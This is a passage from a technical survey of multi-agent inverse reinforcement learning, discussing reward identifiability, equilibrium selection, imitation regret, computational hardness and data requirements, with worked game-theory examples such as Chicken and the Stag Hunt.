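In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate worked out how far a single agent's behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that even very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the reward. With several experts, there are more chances to make such errors, because the model must also describe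 what each expert expects from the others.

The bias is a good reason to consider richer theories, but a new parameter helps only if the data can identify it. A change of partners can identify altruism, and payoffs of known size can identify precision. Without such evidence, an analyst can fit several theories and keep the conclusions they share. In the real merges that Tian and colleagues studied, all three models imply that the merging driver cares about safety and comfort, but they disagree about progress. They agree on much less about the other driver. None of the three includes altruism, so the merging driver's apparent concern for safety could partly be concern for the person in the other car.

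## What observed play reveals about rewards and what it leaves open

Many different rewards will usually fit the experts' play, even if the analyst has an unlimited record of it and the right theory of how the experts choose. An expert's choices are evidence only about the situations that the other experts' behaviour creates, so steady, predictable play leaves most of the reward function undetermined.

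### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains all the rewards under which the observed behaviour would be an equilibrium. If the experts' joint policy $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium, the set is

$$\mathcal R(\pi)=\Big\{(R_1,\dots,R_n)\;:\;V_i^{\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}(s)\ge V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(s)\ \text{ for every } i,\ s \text{ and } \pi_i'\Big\}$$

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) studies this set of feasible rewards directly, so its results apply to any method that picks a reward from the set, whether by a prior, a large margin or some other rule.

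The set is large because each inequality holds the other players' policies fixed at what the analyst observed. Suppose player 2 always takes action $b$. The inequalities then compare player 1's reward for the observed action with the rewards for player 1's other actions, all against $b$. Player 1's rewards when player 2 takes any other action can have any value. Fu and colleagues draw a payoff table with question marks in those cells, and the observed play is an equilibrium whatever numbers replace the question marks.

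The share of open cells grows with the number of players. In a one-shot game where each player has two actions and always takes the same one, each player's inequality involves only two of that player's rewards, out of four with two players, eight with three, and 1,024 with ten. If the other players randomise, more cells enter the inequalities, but only as parts of an average.

### Chicken without the conflict

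Fu and colleagues ran IESAR, their method of solving one problem per expert, on the equilibrium of Chicken in which driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight. They limited the total size of the rewards and let each driver's reward depend only on that driver's own action.

| | Learned reward for swerving | Learned reward for going straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 0.255 | −0.245 |
| Driver 2 | −0.233 | 0.267 |

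Under these rewards, driver 1 prefers to swerve and driver 2 prefers to go straight, whatever the other does. The observed play is still an equilibrium, but the conflict between the drivers is gone, and so is the difference in their stakes. Under the true rewards, driver 1 gains 9 by swerving instead of crashing, while driver 2 gains only 1 by going straight instead of swerving. Both gains come out at 0.5 here, because a driver who always takes the same action reveals which action is better but not by how much.

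The error becomes serious when the partner changes. If driver 2 meets somebody who always goes straight, following the learned reward means going straight too, which causes a crash with a penalty of 10.

Making the reward depend on both drivers' actions would not solve this by itself. The reward table would then include an entry for the crash, but the recorded play would still give no evidence of how driver 2 values a crash.

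Fu and colleagues suggest that the analyst could use a second or third equilibrium. If the analyst also sees driver 1 going and driver 2 swerving, they can infer that each driver prefers to do the opposite of the other, which restores the conflict. To learn the stakes, the analyst must also see the mixed equilibrium, in which each driver goes straight 10% of the time and the other is indifferent between going and swerving. Avoiding a crash must therefore be worth nine times as much as going first. The mixed equilibrium alone would not be enough, because a driver with every preference reversed would also be indifferent.

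Freihaut and Ramponi propose a stricter feasible set, containing only rewards that fit every equilibrium of the true game. This is useful as a standard, but few analysts could apply it, because computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general and people who have settled on one equilibrium have no reason to demonstrate the others.

### New equilibria in the Stag Hunt

A feasible reward can also create equilibria that the true game lacks. In an earlier version of their paper, Freihaut and Ramponi give two sets of rewards that fit a record of two hunters who always hunt the stag together. The table compares them with the Stag Hunt payoffs used earlier. Hunter 1's reward comes first in each cell.

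| Choices | True payoffs | Feasible rewards A | Feasible rewards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 1 hunts stag, 2 hunts hare | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| 1 hunts hare, 2 hunts stag | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Under rewards A, hunting stag is always better, so the true game's other equilibrium, in which both players hunt hare, is lost. Under rewards B, there are two new equilibria, in which one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare. In the true game, the player hunting stag alone would gain 1 by switching to hare.

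Rewards B depend on a tie, because a hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 2 either way. Requiring the observed action to be strictly better would remove both new equilibria, but the problem can still arise in other games. Suppose two shops always charge low prices and earn 1 each. If both charged high prices they would earn 2 each, and a shop that undercut a high-priced rival would earn 3. The record contains no evidence of what a shop earns when its rival's price is high, so an analyst could infer that undercutting such a rival pays less than matching it. High prices would then be an equilibrium of the inferred game, although in the true game either shop would gain 1 by undercutting.

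In a game with several stages, such a mistake can cause a much larger loss. Freihaut and Ramponi build a Stag Hunt in which the first joint choice decides where the players spend the rest of the game. They prove that even an analyst who knows the experts' policy and the dynamics exactly can choose a feasible, non-constant reward and compute an equilibrium for it that has regret of order $1/(1-\gamma)$ under the true rewards. A loss of 1 at every step, for example, adds up to a discounted total of 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma=0.99$.

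This is a worst case. The experts' play is also an equilibrium of the inferred game, and an analyst who selected it would have no regret. The loss occurs when the computer selects a different equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore suggest looking for rewards under which the observed play is the only equilibrium. That would help when the same players play the same game again, but it wouldn't make the rewards correct. The observed play is already the only equilibrium under both the learned Chicken rewards and rewards A.

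In games, even the true reward can leave the outcome open, because equilibria can differ in value. Two hunters who both hunt hare have zero regret under the true payoffs, although each would earn twice as much in the other equilibrium, where both hunt stag. This difficulty doesn't arise with a single decision-maker, because all the policies that are optimal for a reward have the same value.

### Matching behaviour does not limit regret

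Copying the experts accurately does not avoid these problems. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, explain why, using the example of an app that recommends routes to drivers. If every driver follows the recommendations, the app only has to reproduce the results of a good earlier version, and the value gap measures how closely it does so. But a driver may ignore a recommendation, and the result then depends on what the app recommends to the other drivers afterwards, which the regret gap takes into account.

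Let $J_i(\pi)$ be player $i$'s value when everybody follows $\pi$, and $J_i(\pi,\phi)$ the value when $i$ deviates in the way $\phi$ and the others follow $\pi$. With $\pi^E$ for the experts and $\hat\pi$ for the copy, Tang and colleagues split the gain from deviating into three terms:

$$J_i(\hat\pi,\phi)-J_i(\hat\pi)=\big[J_i(\hat\pi,\phi)-J_i(\pi^E,\phi)\big]+\big[J_i(\pi^E,\phi)-J_i(\pi^E)\big]+\big[J_i(\pi^E)-J_i(\hat\pi)\big]$$

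The two firms that deter price cuts by threatening a price war show how large the terms can be. Suppose each firm earns 2 per period at high prices, a firm that undercuts earns 3, and both earn nothing in a price war, which lasts forever. At $\gamma=0.9$, keeping prices high is worth 20. If firm A undercuts the real firm B, A earns 3 once and then nothing, a loss of 17. If a copy of firm B keeps its price high regardless, A can earn 3 in every period, which is worth 30. The three terms are 27, −17 and 0, so A gains 10 by undercutting the copy. The last term is zero because the copy matches every recorded action, but more records of high prices would not reduce the 27.

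Bergerault and colleagues show that an exact match can leave a large Nash gap, a result they base on a theorem by Tang and colleagues. Tang and colleagues also prove that the value gap and the regret gap are the same when there is only one agent.

The danger is smaller when the experts visit every state often. If they visit each state with a frequency of at least $\beta$, the bound on a copy's regret is proportional to $1/\beta$, which is 1,000 when the rarest state takes up a thousandth of the play. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same bound as copying when it is used to imitate the joint behaviour. Tang and colleagues' algorithm MALICE removes the factor $1/\beta$, but it still needs every state to occur in the record. Their other algorithm, BLADES, does not need this because it queries the experts.

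*Learning Equilibria from Data* requires the experts to visit only the states that a player exploiting a copy of their play would visit, rather than every state. Its bound for copying depends on the ratio of how often that player would visit a state to how often the experts do. If the exploiter spends 20% of the time in a state where the experts spend 1%, the ratio is 20, and it becomes infinite if the experts never go there.

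Full coverage is also not enough if the record omits the actions. Bergerault and colleagues construct a cooperative game in which all three states are equally common whether the players choose the same action or different ones. The experts always choose the same action and earn an average of 2/3 per step. A policy that matches only the state frequencies can earn −1 per step, with a Nash gap of at least $\tfrac{5}{3}/(1-\gamma)$.

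Bergerault and colleagues extend their guarantee from experts with dominant strategies, whose best responses never change, to games in which best responses change only a little when the other players' policies do. Their bound on the Nash gap grows with the size of the change in best responses. Near the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, best responses change abruptly. Going straight is best against a partner who goes straight 9% of the time, but swerving is best against one who does so 11% of the time, so a small error in the copied policy reverses the best response. For the same change in the partner's behavior, a noisy driver with a precision of 1 would only reduce its chance of going straight from 52.5% to 47.5%. This supports Bergerault and colleagues' view that adding noise to the players' choices makes copied policies harder to exploit.

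### What noisy play adds

Noisy experts sometimes take every action, so their play contains evidence that perfectly consistent play does not. How often they choose an action also indicates how much worse it is than the alternatives. For a player in a quantal response equilibrium with precision $\lambda_i$, Freihaut and Ramponi derive

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})=\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)+V_i(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\big]$$

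where $V_i$ includes the entropy bonus. The left side is the reward for an action averaged over what the others do. With two players, this gives $|S||A_1|$ equations for player 1, whose reward function has $|S||A_1||A_2|$ entries. Noisy play therefore determines averages at best, and the individual entries remain open.

In Chicken with a precision of 1, each driver goes straight about 22% of the time, which implies that swerving is better by about 1.24 on average. Under the true payoffs, swerving is better by 9 when the other driver goes straight and worse by 1 when the other swerves. But a driver who prefers swerving by 1.24 whatever the other does would behave the same way. If the analyst infers this reward for both drivers, the inferred game has no conflict. Its only Nash equilibrium is for both to swerve, whereas in real Chicken either driver would then gain by going straight.

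Freihaut and Ramponi report that in simple simulated games, rewards inferred from noisy play created no new equilibria in which players choose actions without randomizing. These rewards also correlated better with the true ones than rewards inferred from Nash play did. The results are encouraging, but the Chicken example shows that noisy play does not guarantee them, because the outcome depends on which feasible reward the method returns.

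### When the noisy equilibrium is unique

Freihaut and Ramponi also recommend noisy models because they expect such models to have a single equilibrium. This claim is too broad for general-sum games. They cite *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021), whose convergence result concerns weighted zero-sum games that split into two-player games.

Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, study players who learn by trial and error and keep exploring, which adds noise to their choices. They give a level of exploration above which the players converge to a unique equilibrium in any game. With less noise, there can be several equilibria. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, show that the number of equilibria can change abruptly after a tiny change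 in the noise. In their version of the Stag Hunt, the hunters each get 3 if both hunt stag and 1.5 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one hunting hare gets 2 and the other gets nothing. The table gives the noisy equilibria when both hunters have the same precision.

| Precision | Chance that each hunter chooses stag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 5 | 99%, 65% or 0.06% |

The number of equilibria rises from one to three at a precision of about 2.8. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) reports the same pattern in simulations, with one outcome when players explore a lot and several when the exploration rate is below a critical value.

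Having several equilibria is less of a problem for inferring rewards than for predicting behaviour from them. The formula for the average reward holds at whichever equilibrium the experts play, so the analyst doesn't need to know whether there are others. But prediction requires a rule for choosing among the equilibria, and so does any method that repeatedly solves the game and compares the solution with the observed play.

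The analyst also has no control over how noisy people are. Hunters with a precision of 1 have a unique equilibrium, but they choose almost at random. At a precision of 5, hunters who usually choose stag both choose hare less than once in 18,000 rounds. In theory their play covers every situation, but a real record would probably contain no round in which both choose hare.

### Separable rewards

If noisy play gives only averages, the analyst can assume a form of reward that the averages determine. Freihaut and Ramponi consider separable rewards, which are the sum of a term for each player's action:

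$$R_1(s,a_1,a_2)=R_{1A}(s,a_1)+R_{1B}(s,a_2)$$

Play in two environments can be enough for the analyst to identify the reward up to a constant. In the simplest case, the opponent's policy stays the same and the dynamics change. The opponent's term then has the same average in both environments, so it cancels when the analyst compares them.

Under this assumption, another player's action can help or harm player 1, but it cannot change which of player 1's actions gives the higher immediate reward. In Chicken, going straight gains 1 compared with swerving if the other driver swerves, and loses 9 if the other driver goes straight. A separable reward has to give going straight the same advantage in both cases, as the rewards that IESAR learned do. Separability is much more restrictive than a sum of pair terms, which can represent two-player Chicken exactly.

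However, players with separable rewards can still come into conflict through how their actions jointly affect the next state. Suppose the state records whether the cars have crashed. A large penalty for being in the crashed state doesn't depend on anyone's current action, so it is separable, and both drivers will avoid combinations of actions that lead to a crash. Whether it is reasonable to assume separable rewards therefore depends partly on how the analyst defines the states. The assumption suits collisions better than, say, the immediate annoyance of two people talking at once.

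### Zero-sum games with a few features

In a zero-sum game, both players' choices are evidence about the same reward. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* applies this to one-shot games with noisy players whose precision is known. It assumes the payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, comparing each action with a reference action gives $m-1$ equations for one player and $n-1$ for the other. The weights are unique exactly when $d$ of these $m+n-2$ equations are linearly independent.

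If each player has five actions, the game has 25 payoffs but observed play gives only eight equations, so the analyst can identify at most eight weights. In a general-sum game with separate weights for each player, the limit would be four weights per player, because the opponent's choices would no longer be evidence about that player's weights.

Even when there are enough equations, they may not be informative. In matching pennies, one player wins a stake if two coins show the same side, and the other wins it if they differ. Noisy players choose heads half the time whatever the stake. This gives two equations for one unknown weight, the size of the stake, but the system has rank zero. In such cases, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* returns a set of weights that fit the observed play, allowing for sampling error, instead of choosing one.

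For games with several states, Virk and colleagues combine the equations from all the states, so that informative states can make up for uninformative ones. They assume long-run values are weighted sums of known features. This is harder to justify than the same assumption about rewards, because long-run values also depend on the dynamics and how both players behave.

### The auction test

General-sum games need a different restriction, and Fu and colleagues tested one in a simulated first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The four bidders' valuations of the item varied at random, with means of 1.0 for bidder 1 and 1.33, 1.66 and 2.0 for the others. The researchers inferred bidder 1's reward from equilibrium bids in two ways. The first method used the rules of the auction and left only bidder 1's mean valuation unknown, while the second used a neural network.

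They then lowered the other bidders' mean valuations by 1, gave bidder 1 the inferred reward, and let all four bidders reach a new equilibrium. The table shows bidder 1's average payoff.

| | Original opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Inferred valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Inferred neural-network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Copying the original bids | 0.208 | 0.386 |

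With new opponents, the inferred valuation earned 99% of what the true reward did, and the neural-network reward earned 79%. The neural-network reward did no better than copying, so in this test it lost the main advantage that inferring a reward should have. Chance is unlikely to explain its shortfall of 0.1, because the standard deviation between runs was 0.05 and the table gives averages over several runs. Fu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to ambiguity. Many neural-network rewards fit the original bids, and nothing in the method favored one that would also be right for other opponents.

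The test favoured the one-parameter reward because the simulated bidders cared only about their valuation and the price. A real bidder might also enjoy making a rival pay more. The analyst would still get a single, precise valuation, but it would partly measure spite and might be wrong for an auction with different rivals. A narrow class of rewards makes the answer unique even if the class doesn't include the true reward. Testing the inferred reward on a second set of opponents, as Fu and colleagues did, is therefore a better check than its fit to the original bids.

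Their formal standard for such rewards, player-agnostic rationality, needs a small correction. It requires the best value a player can achieve under the inferred reward to be close to the best value under the true reward, against every possible opponent. Adding 1 to every reward would violate this without changing anybody's behaviour, while an inferred reward that favours different actions from the true one could satisfy it. A more useful standard is that any strategy that is best under the inferred reward should be nearly best under the true one against the same opponents, whoever they are.

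Zhang and colleagues let rewards depend only on the state that an action leads to. If that state records what every player just did, as in their prisoner's dilemma example, any joint reward meets this restriction, so the restriction does not rule any out. They look for a representative reward that makes the recorded actions more likely than the alternatives, and do not claim to recover the true one.

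### The same expert with different partners

Observing an expert with several partners provides the missing evidence directly, without restricting the reward. Suppose a driver in Chicken has a precision of 1. With a cautious partner who goes straight 5% of the time, the driver goes straight 62% of the time. With a bolder partner who goes straight 30% of the time, the driver does so only 12% of the time. Let $g$ be what the driver gains by going when the partner swerves, and $h$ what the driver gains by swerving when the partner goes. The log-odds of the driver's choices give

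$$0.95g-0.05h=0.5,\qquad 0.70g-0.30h=-2$$

The only solution is $g=1$ and $h=9$, the true payoffs. If the driver had preferred one action by a fixed amount regardless of what the partner did, the driver would have behaved the same way with both partners. The analyst can now rule out the rewards that removed the conflict.

Observed play does not show how much the driver values the partner's action in itself. If the driver got an extra 5 whenever the partner swerved, none of the driver's choices in this one-shot game would change. An analyst who wants to know which outcome is best for everybody, not just what each person will do, needs other evidence about such effects.

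The calculation also assumes that the driver knows how each partner behaves. Suppose the driver has just met the bolder partner, still expects the cautious one's behaviour, and so goes straight 62% of the time with both. The equations then give $g=0.5$ and $h=-0.5$, which describe a driver who prefers going straight whatever the partner does. Records from the first few encounters between strangers could therefore mislead an analyst who treats them as equilibrium play.

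In longer games, a change of partner also changes the transition probabilities in the expert's induced MDP. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that this change can replace the second environment that single-agent methods need. For each partner, the values $V_i(s)$ add one unknown per state, so two partners give $2|S|$ unknowns. If the combined equations have rank $2|S|-1$, the average reward is identifiable up to a constant. The theorem assumes that the expert's average reward for each action is the same with both partners. This holds if rewards depend only on the state and the expert's own action, as with the personal rewards of Villin and Dimitrakakis. It generally fails in games like Chicken, where the partner's action directly changes the reward.

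### What remains open in a joint model

A joint model shares most of these limits with the simpler ones. It has separate entries for situations that an induced MDP averages together, but it draws on the same evidence from observed play. Without further assumptions, a joint model of one Nash equilibrium cannot distinguish Chicken from a game with no conflict, and it contains no more information than a single-agent model about states that nobody visited.

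A joint model does have an advantage when an expert's partners change. Solving one induced problem per expert gives a different average reward for each set of partners, and these rewards need not be right for the next set. In a joint model, a single reward function must fit the expert's behaviour with every set of partners, as in the two equations for Chicken.

This advantage requires more varied evidence as the number of experts grows. If nine other drivers can each go or wait, there are 512 combinations of their choices, and a joint reward can give a driver a different gain from going in each one. To determine all 512 gains from average rewards, the analyst would need 512 suitably different patterns of behaviour by the others. A sum of pair terms has only ten unknowns, a basic gain and an adjustment for each of the nine other drivers, so ten suitably different patterns could be enough.

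The smaller number is useful only if the pair terms add up to the true reward, which they don't at the two-car bridge. If the analyst has learned A's payoffs only for crossings by at most two cars, a sum of pair terms implies that A also gains 1 when all three cross, when in fact A loses 10. A joint model leaves that payoff undetermined, but the analyst benefits only by reporting the whole range of rewards that fit, because a joint method that returns a single reward fills in the missing payoff from its prior guess.

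## How computation and data needs grow with the number of experts

Adding experts increases the number of rewards to infer, the computation needed to solve the game while inferring them, and the amount of data required. These three grow at different rates, and a method that avoids one increase may not avoid the others.

### The size of the reward

Suppose there are 100 states and each expert has five actions. In an induced problem, an expert's reward table has one entry for each state and each of the expert's own actions, or 100 × 5 = 500 entries. In a pairwise model, the expert has a table of 100 × 5 × 5 = 2,500 entries for each partner. In a full joint model, the expert's table has one entry for each state and joint action, so each new expert makes it five times as large.

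| Reward entries per expert | 2 experts | 4 experts | 8 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced problem | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Pairwise model | 2,500 | 7,500 | 17,500 |
| Full joint table | 2,500 | 62,500 | 39,062,500 |

For all eight experts together, the totals are 4,000, 140,000 and 312.5 million.

These figures assume 100 states throughout, but the number of states usually grows with the number of experts. If the state records each expert's position and each expert can be in ten places, there are 100 states with two experts, 10,000 with four and 100 million with eight. With eight experts, even an induced problem has 500 million entries per expert. A pair game that leaves the other experts out of the state still has only 2,500 entries per partner, but omitting them can lead to false inferred motives, as at the three-driver intersection.

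The analyst can avoid large tables by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features. With ten features, such as speed and distance to the nearest car, each expert has ten weights, however many experts there are. Chandra and colleagues kept the reward small this way in their pedestrian study. The game itself is no smaller, because the analyst still has to work out how all the experts would behave under each set of weights.

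### Why equilibria are hard to compute

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues note that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. No known algorithm solves PPAD-complete problems in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Part of the difficulty is working out which actions each player uses. In a one-shot game with two players, the remaining conditions are linear once the analyst knows this. But if each player has five actions, each could be using any of 31 sets of actions, which gives 961 combinations for two players and about 853 billion for eight. With three or more players, the conditions also contain products of unknown probabilities, because a player's expected reward depends on the probability of each combination of the other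 players' actions.

Correlated equilibria are easier to compute because their conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so a linear program can find one in a one-shot game. In a game with a fixed number of stages, the analyst can solve one program for each state, working back from the last stage. With eight players and five actions each, the program has only 160 equilibrium inequalities but 390,625 unknown probabilities. The computation is tractable relative to the size of the payoff table, but that table grows exponentially with the number of players.

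Aguirre Salazar and colleagues add that quantal response equilibrium is as hard to compute as Nash equilibrium. This makes sense for games in general, since very precise players behave almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. But the equilibrium is easier to compute for the very noisy learning players that Hussain and colleagues studied, because it is unique and an analyst can find it by simulating the players.

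### Games with short descriptions

Some games with many players have a compact description. Suppose eight drivers choose among five routes, and a driver's travel time depends only on the route and how many drivers take it. The full payoff table has 390,625 entries per driver, but 40 travel times are enough to describe the game, one for each route and each number of drivers on it from one to eight.

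Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers studied how to infer payoffs in such games, which they call succinct. According to Freihaut and Ramponi, they found polynomial-time algorithms for experts in a coarse correlated equilibrium, where no player gains by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to one action. To use the algorithms, the analyst must know the structure of the game, which in the route example means knowing that only the number of drivers on the same route matters. Without that knowledge the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P equals NP.

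Freihaut and Ramponi also take these results to mean that polynomial-time methods for Nash equilibrium are unlikely without further assumptions. One such assumption is that the analyst knows the experts' policies exactly. The Nash conditions are then linear in the rewards, as Lin and colleagues showed, so the analyst can find rewards that satisfy them in time polynomial in the size of the table. The problem is hard when the analyst has to find the equilibrium as well as the rewards.

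### Avoiding repeated equilibrium computations

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, also start from a known equilibrium policy $\pi$. They look for reward parameters $\theta$ that make the players' total gain from deviating as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\pi'}\;\sum_i\big[J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i};\theta)-J_i(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

As before, $J_i$ is player $i$'s value. The algorithm alternates between improving each player's deviation $\pi_i'$ and adjusting the rewards to make deviating less attractive. It never has to solve for an equilibrium, because it tests each deviation against the other players' observed policies.

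The inner problem is therefore a set of single-agent problems, much like those in IESAR. If each player has separate parameters, the whole calculation splits into one problem per player. The joint version is useful when players share a parameter, such as a dislike of collisions, because every player's behaviour then helps to estimate it.

For one-shot games, Goktas and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining regret. The result requires smooth payoffs that are concave in each player's own strategy, and regret that is convex in the parameters. Their bound for Markov games is also polynomial but grows with $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, so halving the allowed regret multiplies it by 1,024.

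The Markov version also needs a differentiable simulator, which returns the rewards and transition probabilities along with their gradients, meaning how much each would change if the inputs changed slightly. Robotics researchers sometimes have such a simulator, but it would be hard to build one for a group of people whose surroundings are poorly understood.

Goktas and colleagues classify the general-sum methods of Lin and colleagues as not running in polynomial time. This seems wrong, at least when the analyst knows the policies and transition probabilities. Linear programs and convex quadratic programs can be solved in polynomial time, and these ones are slow because the joint table they work on is large.

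A method can solve the inverse problem quickly and still return the wrong reward. Goktas and colleagues simulated 500 markets of each of several types, in which buyers spend limited budgets on goods. In markets where a buyer's utility was a weighted sum of the amounts bought, their method recovered the true budgets every time. When it also had to infer how buyers valued the goods, it recovered all the true parameters in only 12% of the markets. The average regret was just 0.012, so most of the wrong answers fit the observed behaviour almost perfectly.

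If the analyst has only recorded histories, the method must find equilibrium policies that reproduce them, so the PPAD-complete problem arises again. In this case, Goktas and colleagues guarantee only a stationary point, where no small adjustment brings an immediate improvement, and the policies there may be far from an equilibrium.

They nevertheless used this version to predict Spanish electricity prices, with half the mean squared error of ARIMA, a standard forecasting method. They describe training data that run to December 2018 and a test period that starts in January 2018, so both methods may have been trained on a year of the test data.

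### How much data the analyst needs

Freihaut and Ramponi give an upper bound on the number of samples needed when experts play a Nash equilibrium without randomising:

$$\tilde{\mathcal O}\left(\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S|\prod_{i=1}^n|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\varepsilon$ is the allowed Nash gap, and the tilde means the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The bound includes the product of the action counts, so it grows as fast as the full joint table. With 100 states, five actions per expert, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and an allowed gap of 1 (a tenth of the largest possible return), the formula gives about 20 million samples for two experts, 506 million for four and 316 billion for eight.

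These figures leave out constants, so their growth is more informative than their totals. They grow because the sampling procedure tries every joint action in every state to learn where it leads. This requires a generative model, which lets the analyst start from any state, choose everyone's actions and observe the next state. A simulator allows this, but an observer beside a public road sees only the joint actions that the drivers happen to take.

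An analyst who already knows how the cars move may need far less data. The factor $\gamma^2$ suggests this, because it makes the bound zero when $\gamma = 0$, where only immediate rewards matter and the transitions are irrelevant. The bound gives an amount of data that is sufficient for one procedure, and a better procedure might need less. The guarantee concerns the set of feasible rewards, so more samples would not identify the true reward within it.

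Measuring how bad an action is takes more data if the experts rarely choose it. For two noisy players, Freihaut and Ramponi's bound has an extra factor of $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the probability of every action. In Chicken with a precision of 1, where each driver goes straight about 22% of the time, this factor is about 430. If the rarest action has a probability of 1%, the factor is 100 million.

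The error bound in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, for two-player zero-sum games, contains the sum of the action counts instead of their product. Its main term is proportional to $|S|(m+n)/\sqrt{T}$, where $m$ and $n$ are the action counts and $T$ is the number of recorded episodes, so the number of episodes needed grows with the square of $|S|(m+n)$. In the running example that square is 1,000,000, while the product of states and action counts is 2,500. These figures don't show which method needs more data, because the two bounds measure error differently.

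### Replacing action counts with features

*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* offers a clearer saving. It studies linear Markov games, where an expert's rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features once the analyst averages over the other experts' policies. Each feature depends on the state and that expert's own action. If the learner can ask the experts what they would do in any state it reaches, the number of questions is at most of order

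$$\frac{H^7d^4B^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. $H$ is the number of steps in the game, and $B$ limits the size of the linear coefficients. The number of states does not appear at all, and the largest action count appears only inside a logarithm.

With a separate feature for each pair of a state and the expert's own action, the running example has 500 features per expert. If 20 were enough, the bound would fall by a factor of $25^4$, or about 390,000. Doubling the length of the game, $H$, would still multiply the bound by 128.

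The product of action counts disappears because each feature involves only one expert's action. Features that depended on all the experts' actions would bring back the exponential growth in the tabular case. These bounds apply to imitating policies. The same assumption is less helpful for inferring rewards, because it describes only each expert's average reward and does not determine the joint reward.

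Using fewer features doesn't always help. In one test, two simulated players raced to a corner of a 3 × 3 grid, and the researchers copied the experts' recorded policies using several sets of features. With 288 tabular features or 80 features based on relative positions, the copies fitted the training data perfectly but could still be exploited. With 262 features from a neural network, the Nash gap fell to zero. When the learner has only recorded data, the features have to connect the states the experts visited with those a deviating player would reach. When the learner could question the experts, it succeeded with both the tabular and the relative-position features, and learned faster with the 80 relative-position features.

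### Neighbours and crowds

When pair tables are too limited and the full joint table is too large, an analyst can use an interaction graph, which links each expert to the few others who directly affect that expert's reward. If an expert has two neighbours, the expert's reward table covers three people's actions and has 100 × 5³ = 12,500 entries, regardless of the group's size. Two pair tables would have 5,000 entries but could not represent a three-way effect such as the penalty on the two-car bridge.

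This assumes that nobody outside the neighbourhood has a direct effect, and it requires the analyst to know who the neighbours are. In traffic, the neighbours change from moment to moment. Influence also spreads over time, as when driver C brakes, causing B and then A to brake, so a sparse reward doesn't guarantee that the game is easy to solve.

In a large crowd, each expert's reward may depend only on how many others take each action, not on which people take it. With eight experts and five actions, the other seven have 78,125 possible combinations of actions but only 330 different sets of counts. The reward then has 165,000 entries per expert instead of 39 million. If all the experts have the same reward function, the analyst can also combine their data to estimate it. This kind of model can represent the two-car bridge exactly, because A's reward for crossing depends only on how many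 others cross.

Even with counting, the table for 100 experts would have about 2.2 billion entries. A mean-field model replaces the individual counts with the crowd's average behaviour, and assumes that the crowd is too large for any one person to change that average. Each person then faces a single-agent problem, and in equilibrium their solutions together produce the average that everyone expected. An analyst who has observed the average can hold it fixed and use ordinary single-agent IRL, so the computation needed no longer grows with the number of people.

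Like the passive model, this one suits a market of many small traders better than one with a few dominant ones. The people must also be interchangeable, or at least fall into a few types, such as car drivers and lorry drivers, each with its own average. The analyst can learn only how people respond to one crowd's average from a record of that crowd. To learn how much drivers dislike congestion, for example, the analyst would need records from both busy and quiet roads.

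### Experts who see only part of the state

Most joint methods assume that every expert sees the whole state. *Dec-AIRL* (Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi, 2023) instead uses a decentralised MDP for two agents who share one reward. Each agent sees only a local state, and the two local states together make up the full state. If the agents interact in only a few states, their rewards and transition probabilities split into separate parts in all other states.

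In one task, two sorters work on onions on a conveyor, and each has 96 local states and six actions. The joint reward table has 9,216 states and 36 joint actions, or 331,776 entries. If the sorters never interacted, two tables of 576 entries each would be enough. The Dec-AIRL algorithm doesn't split the problem this way, because it trains one discriminator on the joint states and actions, much as MA-AIRL does for each expert. Dec-AIRL differs from MA-AIRL mainly in its policies, which use only what each agent can see. A separate value network uses the full state, but only during training.

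The first test was a simulation in which a robot arm fed a person who moved towards the spoon. Demonstrations came from trained policies. The researchers then added small errors to the information about the person, to imitate real sensors. The comparison included Co-GAIL, an imitation method that also assumes access to the full state. The table gives averages over 100 episodes. Unwanted contacts are those anywhere except the mouth.

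| | Steps to finish | Unwanted contacts | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 24.5 | 4 | 148.6 |
| Dec-AIRL | 35 | 7 | 143.2 |
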